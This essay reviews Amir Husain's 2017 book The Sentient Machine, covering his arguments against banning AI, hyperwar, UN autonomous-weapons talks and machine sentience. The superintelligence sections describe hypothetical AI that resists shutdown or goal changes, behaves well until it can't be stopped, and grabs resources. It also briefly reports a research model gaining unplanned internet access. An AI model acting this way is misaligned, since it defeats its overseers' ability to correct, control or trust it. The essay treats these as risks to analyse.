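# Amir Husain's "The Sentient Machine" (2017) and its case against fear of AI

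## The book, its author and the warnings it answered

*The Sentient Machine* is a popular book about artificial intelligence (AI) by Amir Husain, an entrepreneur and computer scientist from Austin, Texas. Scribner published it in November 2017. Husain argues that people should continue developing AI, including machines that think for themselves, because medicine, energy, finance and security now pose problems too large for humans to handle alone. He was responding to Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who had all recently called AI a danger. Husain feared that such alarm might delay technology that people badly need, and he thought "draconian regulation" of the research would be "incredibly harmful to us as a civilization".

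Library Journal's *The Sentient Machine*, a review for librarians, lists the hardcover at 224 pages and $27. Husain meant the book for general readers. In *The Coming Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an interview with the military blog From the Green Notebook, he said the book was about whether people should keep developing AI when they can't know where it leads. He also called it a personal account, drawn from decades of thinking about what humans are worth once machines outwork and outthink them.

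### Husain and SparkCognition

Husain earned his computer science degree at the University of Texas at Austin in 1998. In 2013 he founded an AI company, SparkCognition, which he ran through 2023, according to the university's profile, *Amir Husain*. Its software monitored sensor data from industrial machines for signs of trouble. In Leyva's *Amir Husain, B.S. ’98, Computer Science*, he gave the examples of predicting the failure of a $100 million turbine and preventing a disaster at an offshore oil rig. The company also sold protection against cyberattacks, and SparkCognition (2016) presented this as central to its business.

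The uses of AI that the book was promoted as defending largely match the industries Husain's company served. Scribner promoted the book as a case for AI in security, resource management, finance and energy. Boeing (2017), announcing an investment in the company five months before the book came out, listed customers in energy, oil and gas, manufacturing, finance, aerospace, defense, telecommunications and security. The book also covers medicine, which Boeing didn't list, but Husain said in a podcast interview, WhoWhatWhy's *Be Afraid or Be Involved* (2018), that his company worked in that field too.

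The company's defense business was growing as the book went to press. John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, joined the board in 2016. In August 2017 the company hired Wendy R. Anderson as general manager for defense and national security, according to *SparkCognition Adds Former U.S. Defense Department Chief of Staff, Wendy R. Anderson* (2017), posted by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Two of the book's warmest endorsements come from people with ties to the company, Allen and Greg Hyslop, the chief technology officer of Boeing, which was an investor.

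Husain therefore stood to gain if companies and governments bought more AI and regulated it lightly. That doesn't affect whether an argument is sound, such as his argument that a ban can't be enforced, and he knows things about turbine software from building it that a philosopher wouldn't. His interest matters where readers have to rely on him to choose the examples, report how well the systems work in the field, and give the harms enough room. He also said things unlikely to help sell AI. In the WhoWhatWhy interview, he predicted that machines would do more and more of today's paid work and that new jobs would not replace the lost ones one for one, and he complained that audiences don't like to hear it.

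Husain has stayed in the business and chairs a company that makes humanoid robots for factories. SparkCognition now trades as Avathon, according to the Milken Institute's profile *Amir Husain*. In its review of *The Cybernetic Society*, one of his later books, Publishers Weekly describes him as "cautiously optimistic".

### Narrow, general and superintelligent machines

Husain sorts AI by how widely it can learn. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) is a system skilled at one task or domain. His example, in the WhoWhatWhy interview, is a chess program that can beat a grandmaster but can't drive a car, hold a conversation or pick out an object in a photograph. Husain classed all the AI of 2017 as ANI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be one program that could learn about sports, then law, then art, and keep learning as a curious three-year-old does. Superintelligence is general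 intelligence far beyond the human level, and Husain said nobody was close to it.

He was also cautious about dates. He told From the Green Notebook that many researchers expected AGI in less than two decades, but he thought it would take much longer.

The book blogger Mal Warwick considers the distinction between ANI and AGI central to Husain's argument. Nearly all the benefits Husain cites come from ANI, while the most frightening warnings concern AGI and what might follow it. A reader could therefore accept what he says about turbines and hospitals and still be just as worried about superintelligence.

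### The warnings

Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 and guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat". An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. The headline of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, quotes the best-known line from the talk. Husain quotes that line in the book, along with Musk's follow-up about the man with the pentagram and the holy water who is sure he can control the demon.

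Husain leaves out the sentence before Musk's demon remark. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by the Cambridge research centre CSER, includes a longer extract in which Musk leans towards "some regulatory oversight", national and perhaps international. That is a much more modest request than the demon remark suggests. In the WhoWhatWhy interview, Husain called the remark unhelpful and asked what anyone proposed to do about it: "Ban AI?" Musk doesn't call for a ban in the MIT remarks that CSER printed, so an argument that bans can't work addresses only part of what he said.

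Hawking, the physicist, gave more of a reason. The BBC had asked him about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, which contained some simple AI. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* included the sentence Husain quotes in the book, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In the fuller version in AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), Hawking called existing AI very useful but worried that a full AI could redesign itself at an ever faster rate, and that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete. Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was milder. In a 2015 Reddit answer that Husain also quotes, he said he expected machines to do many jobs first, which would be good "if we manage it well", and to become intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later.

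Before these quotations, Husain gives a long history of people's unease about their own creations, covering the steam engine, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the commandment against graven images and the self-moving servants of the Greek god Hephaestus. The history is enjoyable to read, and it makes Musk and Hawking look like the latest in a long line of nervous people. But explaining why people fear their creations doesn't establish whether this particular fear is mistaken, or whether Hawking's claim about self-redesign is true.

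The tour's first example of a culture of fear is also a poor one, though nothing important in the book depends on it. Husain describes protesters at the 2015 South by Southwest festival in Austin who carried signs reading "Stop the Robots!" Lacina (2015), in *SXSW*, reported within days that the protest was a marketing stunt. One of the organisers told Gizmodo that they were building a dating app. He insisted that he believed what he had told reporters about human morality guiding technology, and he seemed rattled by the attention.

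Two open letters raised a more immediate worry about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time (states dispute the exact definition). In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published a letter from AI and robotics researchers, with Musk and Hawking among the signatories. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. One argument was that such weapons need no rare materials, so they will become cheap once a major power builds them, and will then reach terrorists and dictators. Husain mentions this letter in his opening chapter but wrongly places it after the founding of OpenAI, which came that December.

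The second letter appeared in August 2017, three months before the book. More than a hundred founders of robotics and AI companies, again including Musk, urged the United Nations to find a way to protect people from these weapons and warned of wars fought faster than humans can comprehend. Husain and Allen were predicting much the same thing, which they called "hyperwar", but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Neither letter's warning depends on AGI being possible, because ANI is enough for a weapon that picks its own targets.

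The most developed argument about superintelligence came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom first separates intelligence from goals. Skill at finding means to an end puts little limit on what the end is, so a very capable system could pursue almost anything, even something as pointless as making paperclips. He then argues that certain steps help with nearly any goal. A system built to make paperclips would make fewer if people switched it off or rewrote its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire energy, computers and raw material, since these would let it make more. Such a system could harm people without malice, because they were in the way or were using resources it could put to its own purpose. A weak system couldn't do much to act on these reasons, but a superintelligent one might. It might also behave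 well until its developers could no longer stop it, which makes good behaviour in early tests rather thin evidence of safety. Bostrom presents this as a grave danger, though not a certainty, if people build such a system before they know how to give it the right goals.

The idea spread well beyond philosophy. Khatchadourian (2015) profiled Bostrom for The New Yorker in *The Doomsday Invention*. *How much should A.I. frighten us?* (Bownds, 2018) reproduces a passage from the same magazine in which Tad Friend saw the real risk of AGI as coming "simply from autonomy", rather than from malice or self-consciousness.

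Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, isn't persuaded. He argues that a computer that "wants" to make paperclips must have emotions, and that anything that wants things will live with rewards and punishments, including punishments from us. He adds that AI has developed gradually, which leaves plenty of time to build in fail-safes. The point about emotions seems wrong. A chess program defends its queen without caring about it, and Bostrom's argument requires only that kind of "wanting". A system that can foresee punishment also has one more reason to get out of our reach. Shermer's point about time is better, but gradual progress helps only if people use the time and the faults show up while the systems are still weak.

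Husain knew this argument. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to the readers of From the Green Notebook. But the opening pages of Husain's own book list Bostrom among the worried without giving his reasoning, and in the WhoWhatWhy interview Husain described the fear that AI will kill people as "Terminator-like". Bostrom's argument does not depend on a murderous robot. In the same interview, though, Husain said that safe AI deserved more investment and that his own team was researching it.

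### From a hospital bed to the future of humanity

The book has three parts, "What Is AI?", "Today and Tomorrow" and "The Future". In the prologue, Husain recalls discovering computers as a boy.

Part One opens with Husain's cluster headaches. He woke with the first as a student in Austin, and it felt like a knife through his right eye socket. The attacks came back over the years, lasting days at first and later months. During one of the worst, a hospital neurologist searched a database and found a paper that described only one or two cases of a drastic treatment, a very high dose of a steroid that doctors commonly use for multiple sclerosis. Husain read the paper and agreed to the treatment at once. The attack eased, and after four months the pain was gone.

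He credits the doctor but draws a lesson about luck, because the right doctor happened to be on duty, type the right words and have time to read. Medical papers pile up faster than anyone can read them, and rare diseases will never get much of the best human attention because they affect too few people. He argues that people cannot keep up with all the diseases, "but machines can".

The story is a strong argument for better search tools, but it shows less about the treatment. Husain's headaches had gone away before, once for five years, so one recovery can't establish that the steroid worked. And a doctor and a patient still had to decide to take a serious risk based on one or two reported cases.

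Part Two covers AI's uses in connected devices, health care, financial markets, warfare and cybersecurity, and a chapter called "Mind Hacking" covers its use to profile and sway voters. The cybersecurity argument is representative. Warwick quotes Husain's figures from the security firm Kaspersky Lab, whose products were identifying about 323,000 new malicious files a day, up from 70,000 in 2011. Husain argues that human programmers can't keep pace with that, so defenders need AI, and since attackers will have AI too, "it is only AI that can protect us from AI". SparkCognition sold this kind of protection. Part Three turns to AGI, which Husain calls sentient in a sense of his own, and to what people will live for once machines do most of the work.

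### The three waves of the Internet of Things

The chapter on the Internet of Things, the growing network of objects that carry sensors and processors and communicate with one another, shows Husain's method in full. He begins 2.5 million years ago with stone tools, which channelled human muscle. Animals, wheels and pulleys then multiplied it, and the steam engine replaced it, but a person still had to make the decisions. In 1801 the French weaver Joseph Marie Jacquard built a loom that took its pattern from punched cards, so one machine could weave many designs. Husain treats this separation of instructions from mechanism as the origin of programming. By the time he reaches the present, handing decisions to machines looks like the next step in this history.

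He then predicts three waves. In the first, which he thought was well under way in 2017, devices take measurements that people interpret. For example, a wristband records a pulse, and a sensor on a pump stores temperatures and pressures for an engineer to look at later.

In the second wave, the devices use those measurements to model the world and predict what happens next. Husain imagines a wearable doctor that diagnoses as well as measures. It might watch what its owner eats, estimate the calories, and warn of an ingredient that could set off a deadly allergic reaction. Industrial machines would combine vibration, temperature and pressure readings to model the physics of their own behaviour. Delivery drones and self-driving trucks also arrive in this wave. SparkCognition's turbine software was a product of this kind, and Husain is most concrete here, where he describes his own trade.

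The third wave is "a trillion fully autonomous devices". Fleets of hundreds of thousands of drones dust crops, deliver emergency medicine, police cities and form "autonomous hunter-killer swarms". The devices combine their sensor readings into a picture of the world far richer than human senses can provide, which their human builders largely cannot experience. At this point, Husain writes, "the human starts to leave the loop", and decisions pass to the network.

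This description is striking in a book against fear. Each step looks small and the tone never changes, but between the first wave and the third, people go from reading the instruments to being unable to perceive what the instruments detect. That makes supervision harder just as the machines begin to act alone. None of this requires AGI, because large numbers of narrow systems, linked together and acting quickly, would be enough. Husain's view that AGI is a long way off therefore gives little comfort here.

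He doesn't present any of this as an avoidable mistake. In the WhoWhatWhy interview, he granted that governments might keep a human in the loop for a while, with a person approving each machine decision before it takes effect, but he called that a stopgap. He thought that in many jobs the person would eventually make the work worse, and that in war a side that kept a human in the loop would be slower than an enemy that didn't.

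## Why Husain thinks AI cannot be banned

Husain thinks a ban on AI would fail even if everyone agreed that AI was dangerous. He gave his reasons most fully in the WhoWhatWhy interview. Scientific progress doesn't depend on any one person, so someone will make the discoveries sooner or later. A government that agreed to stop couldn't trust its rivals to stop too, and it would be at a disadvantage if they didn't. It couldn't check on them either, because writing software leaves little to see. Every government would therefore keep working in secret, even if it had signed a ban, and better AI would be the only protection against hostile AI.

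If this is right, it hardly matters how frightening Musk's or Bostrom's warnings are, because nobody could act on them by stopping.

### Einstein, Salam and Weinberg

Husain believes that invention is inevitable. He argues that people are too curious to leave a possible technology alone, and that nobody can undo an invention once it exists.

In the interview, he said that if Albert Einstein had never been born, someone else would have found relativity, perhaps a decade or two later. He also gave the example of Abdus Salam and Steven Weinberg, who worked separately in different countries and arrived at the same theory, for which they shared a Nobel Prize with Sheldon Glashow.

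The examples show that stopping one researcher won't stop an idea. But a ban is different, because its supporters want everyone with the means to build something to hold back together. Discovering that something is possible is also different from building it. Physicists knew by 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction might work, but building the bomb still took a government, several enormous factories and about $2 billion.

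Husain's own estimate of the delay also supports the case for a ban, because people who fear that superintelligence will arrive before anyone knows how to give it the right goals would welcome an extra decade or two.

The book also compares AI with nuclear weapons. According to Quional, in *Book Review*, Husain argues that bad actors get hold of powerful technologies whatever the restrictions. North Korea did get nuclear weapons despite restrictions. But restrictions that sometimes fail can still be much better than none. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine have them, though it's hard to know how much of that is due to treaties and how much to cost or American protection.

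### The prisoner's dilemma

Husain describes the problem between governments as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both hold back than if they both defect. Husain gives no numbers, so the ones that follow are invented.

Suppose our country and another must each decide whether to build a powerful AI system. If neither builds, each gets a payoff of 3. If both build, each gets 2, because both have spent heavily and neither is ahead. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each cell below lists our payoff first.

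| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We refrain** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **We build** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival refrains from building AI, our payoff is 4 if we build and 3 if we refrain. If the rival builds, our payoff is 2 if we build and 1 if we refrain. We therefore do better by building whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and get 2, although both would get 3 if both refrained. A treaty doesn't change this, because each side still does better by breaking it.

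But these payoffs leave out the risk people fear. Suppose a powerful AI system might cause a disaster that hurts both countries, whoever built it. If the expected harm is *d*, both countries' payoffs fall by *d* whenever either one builds. If the rival refrains, we get 3 by refraining and 4 − *d* by building, so refraining is better when *d* is more than 1.

If the rival builds, we suffer the disaster's harm, *d*, whatever we do. Building is still better in that case, because it gets us 2 − *d* and refraining gets us 1 − *d*. The game now has two stable outcomes, one where both countries build and one where both refrain, and which one happens depends on trust.

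How much trust we need depends on *d*. We gain *d* − 1 by refraining if the rival also refrains, and lose 1 if the rival builds. If *p* is the probability that the rival refrains, refraining is better on average when *p*(*d* − 1) > 1 − *p*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/*d*. We therefore need to be more than 50% confident that the rival will refrain if *d* is 2, but only more than 10% confident if *d* is 10.

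A penalty for cheating can have the same effect. If a country caught breaking the agreement loses 3 through sanctions, and inspectors have an even chance of catching it, its expected loss from sanctions is 1.5, which is more than the 1 it gains by cheating. A country that expects its rival to comply then does better by complying too.

The weak point in Husain's argument is his claim that a ban won't work "even if you're scared". A ban can work if both governments believe the danger is great enough. But one government might think the danger is exaggerated, or that its own engineers are careful enough to avoid it, and then it faces the original dilemma again. So the case against a ban depends on how dangerous AI is, how dangerous governments think it is, and whether anyone can detect cheating.

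### Reactors and laptops

Husain thinks AI cannot be banned because its development is hard to detect. In the interview, he said that a nuclear reactor's construction is visible from space, which gives rivals plenty of warning, whereas AI research is just programmers at laptops or desktops.

That describes much AI research in 2017 reasonably well, but not how companies train the most capable models today. Training them takes huge numbers of specialised chips, housed in buildings that are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. That's about the output of a large nuclear reactor, which Husain used as an example of something too big to conceal, in contrast to AI work, which he thought was invisible.

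Seeing a data center doesn't reveal what its owners are doing inside, though. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, so an agreement would need inspectors or some way of monitoring the chips. Smaller systems are even harder to monitor. The software that lets a drone choose its own target can run on the drone, and an army could install it overnight on aircraft that looked legal the day before. Husain's point is therefore much stronger for autonomous weapons than for the giant models that people fear might lead to superintelligence.

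### Would anyone stop first?

Husain said that no government would risk stopping while others carried on. Companies face a similar temptation, but two of the leading ones stopped temporarily in autumn 2026. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend.

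Neither company waited for a treaty, so a competitor can stop without a guarantee that everyone else will. But these were small sacrifices. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Husain could fairly reply that companies pause when they lose little by it, and that a halt of several years would be harder for them to accept.

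He was particularly worried about China. In the interview he said that Beijing had allocated $150 billion in government spending on AI over the next five years, while the American government had spent about $1.1 billion in 2015 and $1.2 billion in 2016. That would be a gap of more than twenty to one a year, but the comparison looks mistaken. In July 2017, the national AI plan from China's State Council set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, for the size of the country's core AI industry by 2030. If this is where Husain got his number, he treated a 2030 target for the size of a whole industry as a five-year government budget. His American figures also covered only unclassified research and left out private companies' spending.

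China did plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, as Husain said, so the rivalry was real. But he made the United States look much further behind than it was. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a US data center. Husain's inflated figure matters because a country that believes it is losing badly will find it hard to consider restraint.

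### Hyperwar

Husain's most concrete argument is about war. Military planners describe combat as a repeating loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts (OODA). A force that completes the loop faster can act again before its enemy has responded to its last move, so a small force can beat a larger one. People are the slowest part of the loop, so once one side removes them, the other is under pressure to do the same.

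He and John Allen had worked this out in "On Hyperwar", an article the U.S. Naval Institute (2017) published in its magazine *Proceedings* that July. They define hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent". Commanders would still set broad aims, but machines would plan, carry out and adapt the mission, making thousands of decisions along the way.

Besides its speed, AI attracts armies because software doesn't get tired and they can copy it onto as many cheap machines as they can afford. Once one drone has learned to attack air defenses, engineers can give the same skill to every other drone. A swarm can gather at a weak point, strike and scatter before the defenders' reinforcements arrive. Robots are also simple to supply, since they need energy and ammunition but no food, clothing or medical teams.

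Allen and Husain illustrate this with two short stories about an American destroyer. In one, set in January 2018, an undetected cyberattack disables the ship's sensors and locks the crew out of its defenses. A swarm of autonomous weapons arrives, the sailors can't react in time, and within minutes the captain orders them to abandon ship.

The other takes place in May 2027. An AI system detects the intrusion in microseconds and works out that a bigger attack is probably coming. The captain, wearing an augmented-reality headset, launches a swarm of defensive drones with a sweep of his hand. Three blasts still damage the ship and kill some of the crew, but it survives. Afterwards the captain reflects that the ship was in most danger wherever a human had to decide or act.

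The story is effective, but Allen and Husain chose its ending. Their AI forms a theory about the enemy and confirms it in less than a second, and the theory is right. A false alarm is more worrying, and speed would make it much worse. One fleet's machines could respond to a threat that isn't there, and the other fleet's machines could respond to them, before an officer has looked at a screen.

Husain was more careful in an August 2017 interview with C4ISRNET, *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict*. He warned that too little human control, too soon, could compromise safety, while too much would leave a side vulnerable to faster enemies. He expected that firing a weapon might still require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in small conflicts and in peacetime, and he left the decision to start a war to humans.

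He also made a humanitarian case for these weapons. A commander can expose a machine to risks that would be unacceptable for a soldier, so a swarm could get close, confirm the identity of a particular terrorist and kill that person with a very small charge, which could save bystanders' lives. Whether it would depends on how reliably the swarm recognises people and on who chooses the targets. A weapon that can find and kill one individual would be just as useful to a dictator.

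Another point in the same interview is in tension with his advice to build. The United States has long had better pilots than its enemies because it can afford to train them. Husain thought AI would shrink that advantage, since a weaker country could load expert AI pilots onto cheap aircraft. *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* (Allen and Husain, 2019), a Taiwanese translation of an article from the previous year, extends the point to whole armies, arguing that their size will matter less once machines take over soldiers' jobs. If Allen and Husain are right, the richest military power has more to lose than most from the spread of these weapons, and more reason to want limits on them.

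Husain has since edited a collection of essays, *Hyperwar*, and in 2021 he and Allen took part in a speaker session for a US Defense Department programme. *AI Will Change War* (2021), their summary, still predicts that machines will take over most decisions, but it describes America's challenge as adopting "safer, more explainable AI systems" while keeping its competitive edge.

### The submarine and Friend's reply

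The book's own war game is more extreme than the destroyer stories. In Quional's account, a North Korean submarine carrying a nuclear missile is approaching American territory. Husain argues that it may be better to let a swarm of autonomous undersea vehicles decide what to do than to wait for a human, because an answer from the chain of command may come too late.

This is about the best example he could have chosen, because radio travels badly through seawater, so undersea vehicles often can't contact their operators, and acting too late could mean losing a city. But if the swarm mistakenly sank a submarine that was only on patrol, it might start the nuclear war it was there to prevent. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Taking the human out of that system would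 have saved time, but it would also have removed the safeguard that worked that night.

There are also options between a total ban and no limits. A commander could decide in advance that the swarm may follow the submarine but attack only if the submarine prepares to launch. A country could accept the ban proposed in the 2015 open letter, which covered only offensive weapons, and still protect its destroyers with automatic defenses.

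Husain concludes more broadly that if an enemy misuses AI, the choice "is really no choice at all: we must fight AI with AI." Tad Friend quoted this line in The New Yorker in May 2018 and replied, "If so, A.I. is already forcing us to develop stronger A.I." Oddly, Scribner reprints the remark among the praise on its page for the book, though it's a pretty sharp objection.

Friend argues that people worry about losing control to a future superintelligence, while Husain describes them as having already lost some control to systems that have no desires. Husain would probably agree that the pressure exists, since he told WhoWhatWhy that an AI arms race was under way. But each country that builds because it has "no choice" gives its rivals the same reason to build, so the belief that nobody can stop is partly self-fulfilling. How much this matters depends on the type of AI, since a better malware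 filter protects its owner without threatening anyone, while a better attack swarm gives the neighbours a reason to get one too.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Husain's favourite evidence that bans fail was the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In January 2018 he said that more than a hundred countries had met for three or four years running without even agreeing on what an autonomous weapon was. He thought this was partly because the term was hard to define, and partly because many of the countries were making progress with the weapons and didn't want a ban.

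The talks have since advanced a little. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported a draft text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month a group of government experts adopted a report on three years of work. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient foundation for beginning work on a treaty. Definitions remained contentious, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), which discusses them, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

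The decisive meeting took place in Geneva in November, under a convention whose 128 member countries make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block the rest. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. A month earlier, the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

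Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft's wording changed on the last night of the UN talks. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia refused. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed. The countries agreed to continue talks until 2028 but did not commit to a binding result. Brazil's ambassador, quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, which is almost word for word what Husain had been saying.

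Husain predicted this outcome well, and his point about countries protecting their own progress looks right, but his prisoner's dilemma explains the outcome less well. In that game, both players prefer mutual restraint to a race, and only distrust prevents restraint. Russia and the United States behaved more like countries that prefer having the weapons to a world where nobody has them. If so, better inspections wouldn't win them over unless they first came to value the weapons less.

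Most of the other countries wanted rules, and they could write a treaty in a forum where Russia has no veto. Governments did this with landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 countries did, and many of them destroyed their stockpiles. But in 2025, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave that treaty because they were afraid of Russia.

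## Sentient machines, superintelligence and human purpose

Husain defended autonomous weapons mainly because he thought rivals would build them anyway. He was much more enthusiastic about sentient machines, which would set their own goals. He didn't think any existed in 2017, but he wanted people to welcome them when they came.

### What Husain means by sentience

Husain defines sentience as the ability to identify a "me" separate from everything else and to give that self a purpose. He writes that humans set the most sophisticated goals today, but that computers might overtake them.

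Most philosophers use the word differently, to mean felt experience. In Wharton's *Are We Building Sentient Machines?*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth counts a system as conscious if it has any subjective experience at all, which includes dogs and bats but not tables and cars. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence and self-awareness.

A system could meet Husain's definition without feeling anything. A delivery robot might track its own position, distinguish its arm from the parcel it is holding, and decide to recharge before the next trip. It would have a model of itself and pursue goals, but that's no reason to think it would have feelings. An animal can also have feelings without meeting the definition. A mouse with a broken leg is in pain, even though it has never given itself a purpose.

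Husain could reply that the robot's purpose belongs to its makers. He would then have to explain what makes a purpose one's own, because people's hunger and curiosity evolved and nobody chose them.

Husain told From the Green Notebook that people would come to wonder whether they could digitally reconstruct their friends and relatives in virtual reality. A good reconstruction of someone's dead mother would use the word "me" and chat about its plans for the weekend. Her children would want to know whether it felt anything, and they couldn't use Husain's definition to find out.

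To judge whether switching a machine off would be cruel, we need to ask if it has felt experience, but whether it would try to stop us depends on its goals. Calling a machine "sentient" encourages sympathy for it, though Husain's definition of the word is closer to what Bostrom worries about, a machine pursuing its goals.

Researchers still have no agreed test for felt experience in a machine. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious. Closer to Truth's *If a computer could speak we could not understand it* points out that this is a much stronger claim than saying LaMDA could talk ably about itself. Chatbots learn from a vast amount of human writing about feelings, so fluent talk about an inner life is weak evidence of one.

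The science of human consciousness isn't settled either. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium reported in *Nature* that it had tested two leading theories on 256 people, and the results contradicted important predictions of both. The same year Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, planted concepts in the internal workings of the company's models and asked the models whether they noticed anything odd. The best model identified the planted concept about a fifth of the time. This suggests the model has a patchy ability to monitor itself, which is relevant to Husain's "me", but doesn't show whether it feels anything.

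### A hundred years, or much sooner

Husain predicts in the book that within a hundred years people will match a feat that took the universe 13.82 billion years, "the creation of another form of self-directed intelligence". This fits his interview remark that AGI would take much longer than two decades. Two decades from the interview is 2037, so he might have had 2060 or 2090 in mind.

The hundred-year forecast may well come true, but the estimate of "much longer" than two decades now looks too long. The leading models of late 2026 can discuss sports, law and art, the subjects Husain used to illustrate AGI, and they have become much better at handling unfamiliar problems.

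ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

AI agents still have large gaps in their abilities. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours. But that was double the figure for March. Husain would be right only if progress stalled for a long time.

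Husain took some comfort from the timing of AGI. He told WhoWhatWhy that we were "not at the cusp" of it, and described the safety work that researchers could do in the meantime. They probably have much less time than he expected.

### The search for knowledge

Husain makes his case for welcoming these machines near the end of the book. It runs roughly like this:

1. Computation is a good way to understand the universe, including the minds in it.
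2. A computer could therefore do, in principle, what a human mind does.
3. Human life gets its worth from the search for knowledge, rather than from paid work.
4. Anything that helps with that search is valuable.
5. AI helps with it, so we should welcome AI, including machines with goals of their own.

The physicist Sean Carroll is wary of calling the universe a computer. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Sean Carroll*, he accepts that the universe processes information but thinks it is more like a computation, because it happens only once, whereas we can put many different questions to a computer.

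Husain could agree with that and still think machine minds are possible. In *The Emperor's New Mind*, the physicist Roger Penrose disputes the second step. Husain recommended the book to From the Green Notebook's readers as a contrarian view. Penrose argues that mathematicians have insights no computer program could reproduce. That argument looks weaker since November 2026, when the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, was proved with AI.

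But the idea that the universe is computation doesn't help us decide what to welcome, because it applies equally to hurricanes and smallpox.

The argument fails at the fifth step. Laboratory mice have contributed a great deal to biology, which is valuable knowledge, but the mice have fared badly. Machines could likewise learn an enormous amount and leave no room for people. They might do this because they were built to seek knowledge, since learning as much as possible would give them uses for land, electricity and metal that we need for other things.

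Husain's wording supports a narrower conclusion. He writes that anything that helps "us in our search of knowledge" has inherent value, and he calls AI "one more stepping-stone". If the search is ours, then discoveries that no human can follow are worth much less, and a future without humans would defeat the purpose of the search. His premise supports machines that work with people and teach them things, but not machines that carry on without us.

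Quional, in a sympathetic summary of the book, describes the sentient machine as humanity's "successor and collaborator". These are very different prospects, because a successor would take our place rather than work alongside us.

Husain also retells the Quran's account of creation, in which God orders the angels to bow to Adam because Adam can acquire knowledge. Husain presents Adam as the first autonomous intelligence distinct from God. The story is an odd choice for reassurance because Adam later disobeys God, though Husain's retelling ends before then.

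### Danger without malice

Husain first responds to the fear of superintelligence by arguing that we shouldn't picture AI as human. He complains in the book that people judge machines by how well they can pass for human, which he calls "a curious form of narcissism". He thinks machines can teach us about kinds of thought unrelated to our own.

That is a good answer to anyone who expects robots to resent us, but not to Bostrom, whose argument doesn't assume that machines have human motives. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Connor Leahy, who campaigns on the dangers of AI, illustrates the point with a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible. The robot smashes through a wall and runs over the cats, so its owner reaches for the off button. The robot blocks the owner's hand because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, even though it has no consciousness or will to live.

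Husain's advice even makes the problem a bit harder for him, because if machine minds will be very unlike ours, we have less reason to expect them to share our sympathy for other people, or the curiosity on which his whole welcome of AI depends. The historian Niall Ferguson quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning of an AI that "does not care for us nor for sentient life in general", and that indifference alone would be dangerous in a system with so much power.

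His second reply, given in the WhoWhatWhy interview, is to invest in safe AI and explainable AI. This is much better because it treats the danger as a real engineering problem. Explainable AI lets people see why a system reached a decision. If a program shuts down a turbine, for instance, an engineer could discover that the program relied on a broken sensor.

With a more capable system, though, people also need to know that the explanation is true. And Husain doesn't show that safety research will succeed before someone builds a superintelligence. He argues that governments will keep developing AI whatever the danger, so he can't assume they will wait for the research to finish.

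### What OpenAI's models did in 2026

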